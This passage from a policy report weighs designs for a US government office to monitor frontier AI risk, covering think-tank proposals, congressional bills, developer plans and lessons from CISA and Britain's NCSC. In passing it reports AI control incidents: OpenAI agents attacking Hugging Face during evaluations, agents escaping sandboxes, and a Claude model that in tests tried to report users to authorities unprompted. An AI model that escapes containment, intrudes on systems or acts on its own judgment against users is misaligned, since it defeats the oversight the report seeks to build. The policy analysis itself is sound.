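Prosecutors should notify the task force, at its request, when they seek to open an AI investigation and before they seek charges or settle a case. The task force could therefore build a fairly complete picture of federal cases, including some that nobody outside the department knows about. If it passed the relevant parts to Clayton's group, the Force would have a source of information that developers do not control. But the memorandum emphasises misuse by foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudsters, so the task force may learn of control incidents only when they also look like crimes.

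Information could also travel the other way. The memorandum does not say whether a voluntary report that reached the Force could be passed to prosecutors, and Ferguson's agency also enforces the law. Company lawyers could reasonably assume that anything sent to the Force might reach both prosecutors and the agency, which is one form of the general problem with mixing information collection and law enforcement.

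### The case for and against the intelligence chief

Clayton drew his own comparison with finance, telling The Wall Street Journal that regulators such as the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had worked out risk models with the industry, according to El Cronista. He used to chair the SEC, whose rules require companies to disclose bad news to investors. That experience is relevant to AI reporting, where the hard questions include what is important enough to disclose and how soon. But the Force has only voluntary agreements, whereas the SEC has statutes, inspectors and penalties.

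The case for the office of Director of National Intelligence is stronger than the case for the man who holds it. The director oversees the agencies that collect information on foreign AI programmes, the subject American developers and testers know least about. If Chinese companies made a sudden advance, he could compare it with American laboratories' private work, provided they told him about it. His office can also store secrets and brief the President. A civilian standards body would struggle to do all of this and might not get the attention of other departments.

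The office is less suited to dealing with companies at home. Federal rules restrict what intelligence agencies may collect about Americans, which generally includes American companies. Developers can volunteer information, but some may not want customers abroad to learn that they send internal reports to the head of American intelligence. Secrecy also makes it harder to warn hospitals and power companies, because their technicians need warnings they can read and act on, and intelligence agencies often have to remove sensitive details before sharing them.

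The Force has also left out CISA, the agency that normally works with such companies. Geller (2026), in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, noted its absence the day after the announcement. Four weeks later, CISA was still missing from public discussion of the Force, and experts said the group could have trouble working with critical infrastructure operators without it (Geller, 2026, *As the White House touts its AI task force*). Ten days after that, the Force met to discuss how to get those operators to report attacks. CISA's absence from the leadership is hard to explain on practical grounds, since it helped write the October practices and receives many of the legally required cyber reports.

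The intelligence chief seems a sensible choice for tracking foreign and American progress and reporting it to the President, but a poor one for receiving urgent reports from companies or warning the public. The Force could leave urgent reports and public warnings to CAISSI and CISA. It would still depend heavily on the person in charge. Clayton had his Senate confirmation hearing for the intelligence post only in July 2026, and the next director may have no experience as a regulator.

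## Proposed American centres: policy institutes' designs and bills in Congress

Before the White House created the Super Intelligence Force, three American policy institutes had each designed something closer to a watch office. All three designs would build on the Commerce Department's testing centre, then called CAISI and now CAISSI. Members of Congress have also drafted bills, some of which would let the government keep a model off the market. None of the four discussed here has become law.

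### Expertise in one office, decisions in another

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank on defence policy, published the broadest plan in November 2025. In *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, Egan, Michaels and Withers argue that besides situational awareness, the government needs policy agility (the ability to change rules quickly when risks change) and incident response (the ability to contain a serious AI incident and learn from it). The three depend on one another. For example, an early warning about a dangerous capability achieves little if the government then takes two to three years to write a rule, a typical time according to the report.

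CAISI would become the federal lead on AI risk and the main source of technical expertise, though other agencies would keep their own specialists. A separate working group, led jointly by the White House's science office and the National Security Council (NSC), would coordinate policy. The report bases this group on the Cyber Response Group of 2016, which meets regularly and can set up a temporary team for a major incident, as it did after the SolarWinds breach of 2020. The new group would also write playbooks listing the legal powers available for each kind of AI risk and the officials to inform as the risk grows.

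If CAISI found that an unreleased model could take over a power company's network without help, it would tell the working group. The group would already have a list of the government's options and know which ones required Congress to act. It would also report to Congress every quarter, so legislators would have heard about the problem before.

The plan relies at first on information that companies volunteer, but it gives good reasons to doubt that this will last. Anthropic was criticised when it disclosed that, in its own tests, its Claude Opus 4 model would sometimes try to report users' misconduct to the police or journalists, even though later tests found similar behaviour in other companies' models. Another developer reportedly received legal advice not to work with the government on tests for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, because the results might create liability.

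Egan and colleagues therefore want Congress to protect whistleblowers now, and want officials to plan how to compel companies to share information if voluntary sharing fails. The most obvious legal tool is section 705 of the Defense Production Act, which lets the president order a study of an industry and subpoena information for it. The government carried out 17 such studies between 2018 and 2024. But the Act's authorisation lapsed a month before the report's cut-off date, so a plan that relied on it might have lacked legal authority when officials needed to use it.

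The budget is unusually specific. It assumes 100 staff on salaries of $190,000, with another 80% for benefits and overheads:

190,000 × 1.8 = $342,000 per person

(100 × $342,000) + $20 million for contracts, grants, events and travel + $5 million for computing = $59.2 million a year

The staff of the centre CNAS proposes would include ten cyber experts, ten biology experts, ten people to monitor the influence of the Chinese Communist Party in AI models and 20 evaluation scientists. Ten more would handle relations with companies, other agencies and foreign governments. The list has no watch desk. Staffing one seat around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or more than four full-time people before allowing for leave. The design is good for analysis during working hours, but a company with an emergency at night or on a weekend would have to call another organisation.

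The plan also includes an AI Security Review Board to investigate major incidents afterwards. Its predecessor in cybersecurity, the Cyber Safety Review Board, completed only three major investigations. It had part-time members and could not force companies to cooperate, and the Trump administration dismissed the members in early 2025. The AI board would have full-time members and subpoena power, and it would offer liability protection in return for cooperation. OpenAI chose which week of the Hugging Face affair METR and Redwood Research would examine, whereas a board with subpoena power could have chosen the dates itself.

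### A direct line to the President

The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes enlarging CAISI into a "CAISI+", which would stay in the Commerce Department and have separate divisions for testing, emergency response and research. The law would make its director the principal adviser on AI risk to the President and the NSC. The director could place assessments in the President's Daily Brief, call emergency meetings of the NSC's senior committees and send "Critical AI Threat Warnings" through the channels used for terrorism warnings.

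This design gives more weight to sudden warnings than the other two do, and it would largely remove the danger Whittlestone and Clark described, that nobody would listen to a measurement office. It is less clear when the director should use the line. The President's staff will learn to ignore the warnings if the threshold is low, and the warnings will come late if it is high. OpenAI itself let its evaluations resume after the server compromise of 5 July 2026, and a director with the same facts might well have decided not to disturb the President.

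The memo also gives the most detail about equipment. Some tests require the model's weights, so the centre would have to hold a copy, which foreign intelligence services would want to steal. The memo cites an estimate that the computing cluster would need only 128 to 512 advanced chips, compared with the 16,000 that Meta used to train Llama 3.1. But the cluster would have to be disconnected from outside networks and defended against the most capable states. The memo acknowledges that if such a facility is not ready in time, the centre cannot safely hold weights. It could meanwhile borrow classified computers from the Energy Department's laboratories.

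The centre would cost $155 million to $275 million to set up and $67 million to $155 million a year to run, with 80 to 150 technical staff. It would take at least 18 months to reach full capacity.

The Federation of American Scientists is cautious about legal powers and leaves them to a White House study, which would consider mandatory incident reports backed by subpoenas, guaranteed access to models for testing, and authority over large computing facilities. Its memo proposes stronger oversight than the other two designs. Congress would authorise the centre for five years and receive annual reports. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, would assess the centre after three years, and the National Academies would judge its scientific work. These reviews would show whether the centre was effective, but not necessarily whether it protected companies'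 secrets carefully.

### Foresight for a race with China

*Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (Mahmood, 2026) comes from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump officials. Mahmood argues that a small office following trends in computing could have predicted AI's demand for electricity by 2022 at the latest, which nobody in government did. The government could then have removed obstacles to building power plants before the shortage arrived. An office on this model would look for regulations to repeal as well as for dangers.

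The brief proposes CAISI and the State Department's Bureau of Emerging Threats as two "hubs of strategic foresight". The department created the bureau in 2025 to anticipate how adversaries might use advanced technology. At CAISI, a frontier analysis unit would receive voluntary, confidential reports from American companies on where AI development is heading. The unit would also help intelligence agencies decide what to collect on foreign programmes, and would combine their findings with the companies' information in a quarterly report with a classified annex. Its readers would include the national security adviser, the Director of National Intelligence and the leaders of the congressional committees on intelligence and China.

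The exchange with the intelligence agencies is the best idea in the brief, because analysts who know what American laboratories have just achieved, and what equipment they needed, can say what to look for abroad. Neither of the other designs explains this as clearly.

Mahmood proposes giving CAISI $50 million to $100 million a year. When he wrote, CAISI had 20 to 30 full-time staff, and the standard federal pay scale stopped at $195,200, while the median software engineer in the AI industry earned over $500,000. One of his proposals for staffing it is to send people from the US Tech Force, an Office of Personnel Management programme that places technologists in government for one or two years.

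The brief relies too heavily on trends. Its claim that "straight lines on graphs could have told us the future" is fair for electricity, because demand builds up over years. Trends are less reliable for predicting capabilities, as UK AISI found when two new models exceeded even its revised trend for cyberattacks. A quarterly report could also miss a model such as Mythos Preview until its developer announced it.

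The brief does not list control incidents among CAISI's tasks. It also proposes that the centre act as a "front door" where companies can ask for help, including with deregulation. A company seeking help may share its forecasts more readily, but it has less reason to disclose control incidents, such as its agents escaping.

| | Egan and colleagues | Federation of American Scientists | Mahmood |
|---|---|---|---|
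| Host | CAISI, in Commerce; policy group led by the White House science office and the NSC | Enlarged CAISI, in Commerce | CAISI, in Commerce; Bureau of Emerging Threats, in State |
| Main task | Lead federal work on AI risk | Test models and warn the President | Foresee trends and track foreign competition |
| Information | Voluntary reports and model access; whistleblowers; a plan for compulsion | Its own tests; intelligence; emergency access to models | Voluntary confidential reports; intelligence |
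| Powers over companies | Subpoenas, for the review board only | Left to a study | None proposed |
| Staff | 100 | 80–150 technical staff | No target given |
| Cost a year | $59.2 million | $67–155 million, after set-up of $155–275 million | $50–100 million for CAISI |
| Safeguards | Quarterly reports to Congress; published criteria for choosing investigations | Five-year authorisation; outside reviews; annual reports | Mandate in law; ban on diversity programmes |

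The institutes disagree less about funding than their ranges suggest. Egan and colleagues put UK AISI's budget at $88 million, which falls within both of the other ranges.

### Four bills

The strictest and oldest of the bills is the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (S.5616), which Mitt Romney and four other U.S. senators introduced on 19 December 2024. It expired when that Congress ended two weeks later, but it remains a useful example of a proposal for a watch office with real powers.

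The bill would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in Commerce, led by a Senate-confirmed official. Eight agencies, including the NSA and CISA, would each have lent it at least one employee for a year or more. The office would have designed a test for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks. Developers would have had to run the test on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations and submit the results before release. The office would then have had 90 days to review the results and could have prohibited the release if it found the safeguards insufficient. Anyone who knowingly released a prohibited model would have faced up to ten years in prison, and other violations could have been fined $1 million a day. The bill would have authorised $50 million to carry out these provisions.

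Owners of large data centres would also have had to report each one's location and owner. The threshold was a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations a second. With chips that each perform 10^15, as in the earlier example, that means:

10^20 ÷ 10^15 = 100,000 chips

The 60,000-chip data centre in that example falls well below this threshold, but in 90 days it could train a model using 1.9 × 10^26 operations, nearly twice the bill's threshold for models. The office could therefore have been responsible for reviewing a model without knowing about the data centre that trained it.

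The more serious gap concerns events inside companies. The bill defined deployment as giving access to a model outside the developer's custody, so internal use would not have triggered a review. It also barred the office from requiring tests for risks outside its list, such as loss of control. Officials would have had the power to stop a launch, but the bill did not require companies to report incidents, such as an agent escaping during training.

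The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would instead set up a testing programme in the Energy Department. Developers of the most advanced systems would have to take part and hand over information before release, and the tests would cover loss of control. As introduced, the bill does not require systems to pass the tests, so a company that cooperated fully could still release a system after an alarming result.

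Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a milder bill, the Great American AI Act, as a discussion draft in June 2026. According to Khan (2026), whose *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* critiques an OpenAI proposal with the same title, the draft implies about $100 million a year for CAISI and includes incident reporting. She argues that, at that level of funding, salaries and building classified facilities would constrain the centre more than computing power, because running a model to test it costs far less than training it. The draft comes closer than the other bills to funding the office that the three institutes describe. Its incident reporting would also give that office information that the institutes' designs mostly rely on voluntary cooperation to obtain.

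Senator Edward Markey's bill of September 2026 would create an investigation board. Such a board starts work after something has gone wrong, so it cannot replace a watch office, but it can establish why warnings failed. The Cyber Safety Review Board's record suggests that the new board's effectiveness will depend heavily on whether it can compel companies to hand over evidence.

The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any of the last three proposals that has not passed by then will have to start again in the next one.

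### What OpenAI and Anthropic asked for

Two frontier developers published their own plans in June 2026, eight days apart. Both would be subject to any law Congress passed, so they have an interest in how strict it is and whom it burdens.

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes to make CAISI a permanent institution whose director reports to the Commerce Secretary or another cabinet-level official. Once CAISI has enough staff and expertise, developers would have to submit the most capable models to it for testing before public release. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release, and the developer would publish the findings and its response to them. If CAISI missed its legal deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. Congress would also override state laws that cover the same risks.

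Other parts of the plan would give a watch office much of what it needs. Assessors certified by CAISI would periodically examine companies' internal use of AI, their security and their progress towards "recursive self-improvement", in which AI speeds up its own development. CAISI would pass what it learned to policymakers. The plan goes further than any of the three institutes' proposals in opening companies to regular outside inspection.

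But the law OpenAI asked for in June would have required reports only of incidents "involving deployed models", so it would probably not have covered the attack on Hugging Face six weeks later. The company's voluntary promise in September was considerably broader.

Anthropic's proposal would give the government more power, including the ability to "block or deter" the deployment of models that could cause catastrophe through biological weapons, cyberattacks, uncontrolled behaviour or automated research, according to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic says government should be able to halt catastrophic AI deployments* (2026). These models would also face stricter oversight before release. Khan compares the proposal to aviation regulation because the government could also reverse a deployment that failed its tests. Anthropic also urged Congress not to override state AI laws until federal standards exist,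 according to The American Bazaar's *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations till federal standards* (2026). Anthropic says in its *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) that it is more confident in some parts of the plan than in others.

Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse the company of trying to lock in its dominance or of using frightening scenarios as marketing. Anthropic had filed to sell shares to the public that month. The suspicion is reasonable, because a large company can afford compulsory testing more easily than a small rival can. But it also applies to OpenAI's plan, and it does not settle whether either plan is right. It is more useful to ask whether the rules would hold if the company later wanted to ignore them.

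Khan, who works at the Institute for Security and Technology, a policy group in California, raises a similar question about OpenAI's text. Her main objection is to what happens when CAISI misses the testing deadline. If CAISI had enough people to test four models at once and five companies finished models in the same month, the fifth model could go on sale untested without its company breaking any rule. The requirement would be weakest when the testers are busiest, which may well be when progress is fastest. She suggests that a missed deadline should lead to a short extension instead.

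Her second objection is that Congress could override the state laws in a day, while CAISI would need years to develop the tests and certify the assessors, so companies might face neither regime in between. She also notes that "severe risk", on which several of the plan's duties depend, is undefined, and that there is no agreed way to measure recursive self-improvement. OpenAI wants CAISI to work with developers to create one. Khan accepts that CAISI needs the developers' expertise, but wants it to publish its methods and keep the final say, because whoever sets the benchmark largely decides what counts as dangerous.

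She also questions whether the assessors should be private firms. Governments usually rely on certified private assessors when there are too many assessments for officials to handle. There are about five frontier developers, so government staff could do the work themselves, without creating an industry of assessors paid by the companies they assess. This seems especially right for a watch office, since officials who have seen the inside of a laboratory will be better at interpreting its next report.

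### Where the office should sit

The three institutes, OpenAI, S.5616 and the Great American AI Act would all put the work in the Commerce Department. The best argument for this is that Commerce already has the people and the relationships with companies. Anthropic and OpenAI have both described how CAISI and UK AISI found weaknesses in their models' defences against misuse, so companies benefit from the contact. The main argument against it is that Commerce also exists to promote American business, so the head of CAISI may hesitate to warn about a product that the department is helping to sell abroad.

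The Energy Department has the stronger case for handling classified information. Its laboratories design nuclear weapons and run classified computers, and testing whether a model can help build such a weapon requires data that few other institutions are allowed to hold. But the department could lend its experts and computers without running the office, as the Federation of American Scientists proposes. Companies would then have a single point of contact, and the most sensitive tests could still take place inside a weapons laboratory.

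An intelligence agency would see foreign programmes best, but having domestic companies report to it would be awkward, for the same reasons that apply to the Super Intelligence Force. A new independent agency would be free of Commerce's commercial interests, but it would have to compete with CAISI for the same few experts, and Khan warns that new agencies often disappoint when they try to build several unfamiliar capabilities at once. S.5616 proposed a compromise in the form of a new office inside Commerce, whose head would need Senate confirmation and a background in national security.

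The Commerce Department still looks like the best host, provided that Congress writes the centre's mandate into law so that each new secretary cannot rewrite it. Since the institutes published their designs, the White House has instead given leading roles to the NSA and the Director of National Intelligence.

### Whether to compel information

The argument for voluntary sharing is that it can start at once and that companies will tell a body they trust more than they would tell an inspector. A legal duty to report needs exact definitions, and companies may then report only what those definitions cover. Khan points out that Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022 and that four years later officials had still not settled which incidents must be reported.

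The best reply, based on evidence that Egan and colleagues collected, is that under voluntary sharing the company that looks hardest for problems appears to have the most dangerous models, and its lawyers will advise it to stop. Requiring every company to share removes much of that disadvantage. CNAS recommended compulsion only if voluntary sharing proved inadequate, and OpenAI's delay in telling Australia about the Medicare intrusion should count as evidence that it is. To cover incidents that companies have not yet found, Congress would also need to require them to monitor.

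### Whether the office should be able to block a release

An office that can only monitor companies may learn more, because staff will speak more freely to an official who cannot cancel their launch. It also means that no single official can delay a valuable product by mistake. OpenAI's version adds public disclosure, so a company that ignored a warning would have to do so openly.

The reply is that disclosure and lawsuits take effect only after the harm is done. Khan thinks they may be enough for most risks but not for the worst ones, because a court cannot undo a catastrophe. An official who foresees a catastrophe but has no power to prevent it must persuade a company to wait, even though the company may lose billions by doing so.

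In American aviation, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents and can only recommend changes, while the Federal Aviation Administration can ground an aircraft. Congress could similarly let CAISSI collect and interpret reports and give another official the power to act on them. The person who received a company's report would then not decide the penalty, but companies would know that CAISSI might pass on bad news, so the split would only partly protect their candour.

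A power over releases would also have done little to prevent the attack on Hugging Face, which came from unreleased models. To stop it, an official would have needed to know about the compromised server and have the authority to suspend an evaluation inside OpenAI.

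## Cyber watch centres: CISA and its counterparts

Cybersecurity has the longest record of companies reporting trouble to a government watch office. The United States has run such an office around the clock since 2009, now as CISA's operations centre, CISA Central. Congress has encouraged companies to share information with it voluntarily for more than ten years, and CISA has been preparing since 2022 to require them to do so. Neither approach has worked well enough for an AI centre to copy it unchanged.

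### How reports come in and warnings go out

Civilian federal agencies must report security incidents to CISA. Regulators or government contracts require some companies to report, and anyone else may do so voluntarily, according to CISA's *Supporting Statement for Paperwork Reduction Act Submissions*. CISA intends to forward reports to a company's regulator where it has an agreement to do so, which could spare the company from filing the same facts twice. CISA also runs sensors on agencies' networks and receives technical data automatically from companies and foreign governments.

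CISA's online incident form takes about half an hour to complete, including gathering the facts, and doesn't require signing in, according to Help Net Security's *CISA tweaks cyber incident form to spot attacks that might be linked*. In November 2026 CISA revised the form to use terms from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques. If two hospitals and a water company pick the same technique from a list, an analyst can spot a connection they might have missed in three free-form descriptions. Reports of control incidents will be harder to compare until AI developers have a similar common list.

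CISA rates incidents on eight attributes and combines the ratings into a score, which corresponds to one of seven severity levels. The reporting agency describes the damage, the data lost, the effort needed to recover and the part of the network affected. CISA's own analysts judge who the attacker is, how far other industries depend on the victim and how bad the effects could become. This division is sensible because a victim knows what has stopped working but rarely knows whether a foreign intelligence service is responsible. At the third-highest level, CISA suggests that the agency declare a major incident, which the agency must report to Congress within seven days.

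CISA Central then sends different versions of its information to different people. The table is based on the product summary CISA gives to partners.

| Product | When CISA Central sends it | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Operations Summary | Daily | CISA's leaders, selected staff and partners |
| Daily Operations Report | Daily | All levels of government; industry partners |
| Ransomware Reporting Summary | Daily, without victims' names | CISA's leaders, regional offices and selected staff |
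| Senior Leadership Note | When an incident emerges; may name the victim | A limited group inside the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) |
| Awareness Message | When CISA takes an interest in an event | CISA and other government bodies |
| Situation Report | During an event that affects critical infrastructure; first version within 60 minutes | Partners in general |

An AI centre could borrow the practice of naming the victim to a few officials and withholding the name from everyone else. This would protect AI companies less well than it protects ransomware victims. An unnamed ransomware victim could be any of thousands of hospitals and schools, but there are about five frontier developers, so readers of an anonymous report could often guess which one it was about.

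### From one report to a public warning

Under CISA's rules, a federal agency must report an intrusion within an hour of its security team identifying it, even if the team can only estimate the damage. CISA must reply within an hour of receiving the report with a tracking number and a risk rating. The agency can explain later how the intruder got in, because CISA moved the analysis of causes to the end of the process to get the first notice sooner.

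If the intrusion affects critical infrastructure, CISA Central can send its partners a situation report. The agency can submit a copy of the malicious code under its incident number. According to CISA (2024), CISA automatically shares technical indicators, such as the address of the attacker's server, with certain other federal bodies in real time. If the intruder used an unfixed flaw in the appliance, CISA can add the flaw to its public catalogue of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities and order every civilian agency to fix it by a set date.

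A warning that CISA issued in October 2026 began with the security company Volexity, which discovered attackers using three previously unknown flaws in VPN appliances made by Ivanti. Intruders had also used Ivanti products to break into CISA in 2024. Volexity reported the attack to Ivanti, which updated its public advisory. CISA then added two of the flaws to its catalogue on Friday 30 October and told agencies to fix one by Monday and the other by 13 November, according to Help Net Security's *CISA to federal agencies* (2026). Agencies also had to look for signs that someone had already got in. Ivanti's own checking tool did not detect the attackers' activity, so a clean result was weak evidence that an appliance had not been compromised.

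In this case a private company detected the attack and the manufacturer explained the flaw. CISA made the warning hard to ignore because it can order civilian agencies to act, though it can only advise most companies. An AI watch office without any such power would have to rely on persuasion to get its warnings acted on.

### How CISA divides the work with the FBI and the intelligence agencies

The government's draft national response plan, published by CISA (2025), divides the response to a cyber emergency into four lines of effort. CISA leads "asset response", helping victims repair their systems and warning others who might be attacked next. The FBI leads "threat response", investigating and pursuing the attacker. The Cyber Threat Intelligence Integration Center, part of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, leads "intelligence support". The fourth line is the victim's own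 response.

The Obama administration created the Cyber Threat Intelligence Integration Center in 2015 because no single office was responsible for combining what the intelligence agencies already knew about foreign hackers. It is a fusion centre, which means it analyses intelligence that other agencies collect. One of them is the NSA, which intercepts foreign communications and also protects military and classified systems. In August 2025 the Director of National Intelligence announced a plan to fold the centre's work into other parts of her office, so even a function that seemed settled can lose its dedicated centre.

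If a ransomware gang attacks a hospital, CISA helps to fix the vulnerability, the FBI looks for the gang's members and intelligence analysts assess whether a foreign government protects the gang. The hospital can talk fairly freely to all of them because nobody suspects it of the crime. A control incident fits this arrangement much less well, because the developer needs help to contain its agent but is also the party that investigators will want to question. If OpenAI's agents enter another company's servers, one office would owe OpenAI confidentiality as its adviser while another collected evidence for the victim.

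### Voluntary sharing since 2015

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 tried to remove companies' legal reasons for withholding information about cyber threats. It protects them from certain lawsuits, including antitrust claims, when they share this information with the federal government or each other, as Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) explains. The protection covers "cyber threat indicators", which describe an attack, and "defensive measures", which detect or block one. It does not cover liability for the poor security that let the attacker in.

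The Act also led to Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), a free service that CISA started in 2016. When one participant's computers identify a malicious server, they send its address to CISA, whose system passes it to the other participants. Their computers can then block the server before anyone has read a report. The yearly totals come from *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), a review by DHS's inspector general.

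| Year | Participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 188 | 1.7 million |
| 2018 | 252 | 4.4 million |
| 2019 | 268 | 4.6 million |
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

The inspector general had already reported in September 2024, as quoted in The Record's *CISA pledges to resolve issues with threat sharing system after watchdog report*, that participation had fallen from 304 organisations in 2020 to 135 in 2022, and that the sharing of indicators had fallen by 93%. The legal protections were in force throughout, so their absence cannot explain these declines.

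One cause was that a large federal agency stopped contributing over security concerns about moving data from its own system into AIS. Another was that CISA had no strategy for recruiting contributors. It stopped promoting the service in May 2022 without explaining why, and at least one major organisation learned of AIS only through its own research. CISA also could not tell the inspector general what the service cost, because it had not kept the records.

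The recovery in 2024 depended largely on one cybersecurity company, which joined that March and added more than four million items to the collection for federal agencies and more than four million to the public one. Without those items, the year's total would have been at most about 2.3 million, and the figures could collapse again if the company leaves. The number of participants was still 65% below its peak.

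Volume is a poor measure of success, because ten million addresses of servers that attackers have abandoned are less useful than the address of one they still use. The inspector general asked 135 participants for their views and heard from only ten, all private organisations. The participants he interviewed said AIS was useful, but those who liked it were probably more willing to talk.

An AI centre would start with even fewer contributors. If one of five developers stopped cooperating, the centre could lose information about a large part of frontier development, and more data from the others would not replace it. The CISA episode suggests that the centre should employ people whose main job is to keep companies contributing, and should report which companies have stopped as well as how much data it has received.

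### What happened when the law lapsed

Congress set the 2015 Act to expire after ten years and let it lapse on 30 September 2025. Stopgap spending laws have since revived it, but it has lapsed twice, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). The latest extension was due to end on 11 December 2026.

A longer renewal has support from both parties. The House version of the annual defence bill would extend the Act through 2035, and 35 business associations have asked Congress to keep that provision, as MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports. Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible, is the main obstacle to a stand-alone bill. He wants the law to bar the government from pressuring social media companies over what people post. His objection has little to do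 with sharing technical data about attacks, but he can still block the renewal.

The lapses make a rough natural experiment. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange intelligence about attacks, told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" in sharing without a long-term extension. He thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organisations from starting to share. That seems plausible, because companies that already share have procedures and contacts in place, while a newcomer's lawyers have good reason to wait. But this is one well-placed person's impression, and the lapses were short.

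A new AI centre would consist entirely of newcomers, so such uncertainty would probably affect it more than it did the Cyber Threat Alliance. It would also need different legal wording. Daniel thinks the Act's present definitions could cover much of what AI companies need to share, but would add terms for threats such as distillation attacks, in which somebody copies a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. The Act was not written to protect reports in which a developer mainly describes its own failure, such as its agent leaving a sandbox, rather than an attack by someone else.

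### SolarWinds: an intrusion the sensors missed

As well as receiving reports from others, CISA monitors traffic on agencies' networks through a system called EINSTEIN. In 2020 that system missed one of the most serious intrusions the US government has suffered. Russia's foreign intelligence service broke into SolarWinds, a Texas software company, and hid malicious code in updates to Orion, a program that organisations use to manage their networks. SolarWinds began sending out the infected updates in March, and up to 18,000 customers installed them. The intruders then exploited a much smaller group, including nine federal agencies and about 100 companies.

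EINSTEIN mainly compared traffic with the signatures of known attacks, and this attack had no signature yet. The code arrived in an update that carried SolarWinds' genuine digital signature. It lay dormant for up to two weeks and then disguised its messages as ordinary Orion traffic.

FireEye, a private security company, uncovered the operation in December 2020 while investigating a breach of its own network. Its staff noticed that someone had registered a second phone to an employee's account, and eventually traced the intrusion to Orion. FireEye published its findings on 13 December, nearly nine months after the first infected updates. That same day, CISA ordered civilian agencies to disconnect Orion.

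After FireEye explained what to look for, CISA used EINSTEIN to find suspicious traffic from several agencies. The evidence had been available, but nobody had known how to recognise it. The same was true of the break-ins that Anthropic later found in its old test runs.

The Justice Department noticed odd traffic from a trial copy of Orion in May 2020 and says that it told CISA at the time. The department consulted SolarWinds and outside security experts, but none of them worked out what the traffic meant. If the department's account is right, CISA received a report about half a year before the breach was discovered, but the report did not lead to an earlier discovery.

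For an AI centre, the episode shows the risk of relying on a list of known bad behaviours, because the most important incident may not be on it. It also suggests that developers' complete transcripts would be useful, because investigators could search them again once somebody learns what to look for. Summaries written at the time would leave out whatever the writer had thought unimportant.

### The 2022 reporting law and its unfinished rule

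FireEye had no general legal duty to tell the government what it had found. Fifteen months later, partly in response to SolarWinds, Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA). The act will require organisations in critical industries to report a substantial incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it has happened, and a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it. If CISA suspects that an organisation has failed to report, it can request information and then issue a subpoena.

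None of this applies until CISA finishes the rule that sets who must report and what counts as substantial. CISA proposed a rule in April 2024, and the Act required a final version within 18 months, by October 2025. CISA missed that deadline and a later target of September 2026. On 1 October 2026, about a year after the legal deadline, it sent the final rule to the White House office that reviews regulations, where it was still pending on 11 November, according to MeriTalk (2026). Such reviews can take 90 days or more.

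Much of it came from the rule's breadth. CISA estimated that its 2024 proposal would cover about 316,000 organisations in 16 sectors. Companies objected to the cost, the unclear definitions and the overlap with reports they already owed to other federal agencies. CISA could address the overlap through agreements that let a report to one agency count for both, but each takes time to negotiate. National Law Review (2026) expects the rule to take effect in early 2027, almost five years after the Act.

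An AI reporting law would avoid some of these problems because it would apply to only a handful of companies, and officials could discuss the wording with all of them in a week. Officials would still have to decide what counts as an incident. Congress could shorten the wait by writing the main definitions into the law and having the reporting duty start on a fixed date, whether or not the detailed rule was ready.

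CIRCIA would be a poor substitute for such a law. It requires reports from organisations that suffer an incident, so in a case like the July attack Hugging Face might have to report, but being the source would not oblige OpenAI to do so. As proposed, it also covers only events that actually endanger data or systems, which excludes near-misses. The 72 hours start only when the victim realises that something is wrong, so the same rule in Australia would not have led to an earlier report of the Medicare intrusion.

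### Britain's National Cyber Security Centre

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which opened in 2016, is part of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency and the nearest British equivalent of the NSA. Its rough American counterpart, CISA Central, is not run by the NSA. The NCSC helps victims of serious attacks, publishes advice and warns organisations when it sees signs of trouble on their networks.

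The arrangement makes it quicker to turn secret intelligence into a warning. An analyst who learns from intercepted messages that a foreign group is preparing to attack water companies works for the same organisation as the people who advise those companies. Somebody must still remove details that would reveal the source, but one director can decide what to remove without departments having to negotiate.

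The NCSC does not regulate companies, but other bodies can fine them for poor security, including the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law. Under a 2023 agreement, the NCSC does not give the commissioner information that a victim shared in confidence unless the victim consents. The commissioner may also reduce a fine for a company that worked with the NCSC. Companies therefore have a reason to ask for help early and some assurance that doing so will not be used against them. The Super Intelligence Force has not offered AI developers anything comparable.

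In the year to August 2025 the NCSC dealt with 429 incidents, of which it judged 204 nationally significant, up from 89 the year before. The rise may reflect more attacks, better reporting or both. The NCSC's connection with an intelligence agency has not stopped British organisations from reporting incidents. This only somewhat weakens the case against letting the American intelligence chief receive urgent reports from AI companies, because the NCSC has a separate name, its own public staff and years of published advice, all of which the Force lacks.

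Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as introduced in November 2025, required companies in essential services to notify both their regulator and the NCSC within 24 hours of a significant incident and to send a fuller report within 72 hours. The NCSC would get the information without having to enforce the rule.

### What staff cuts did to the service

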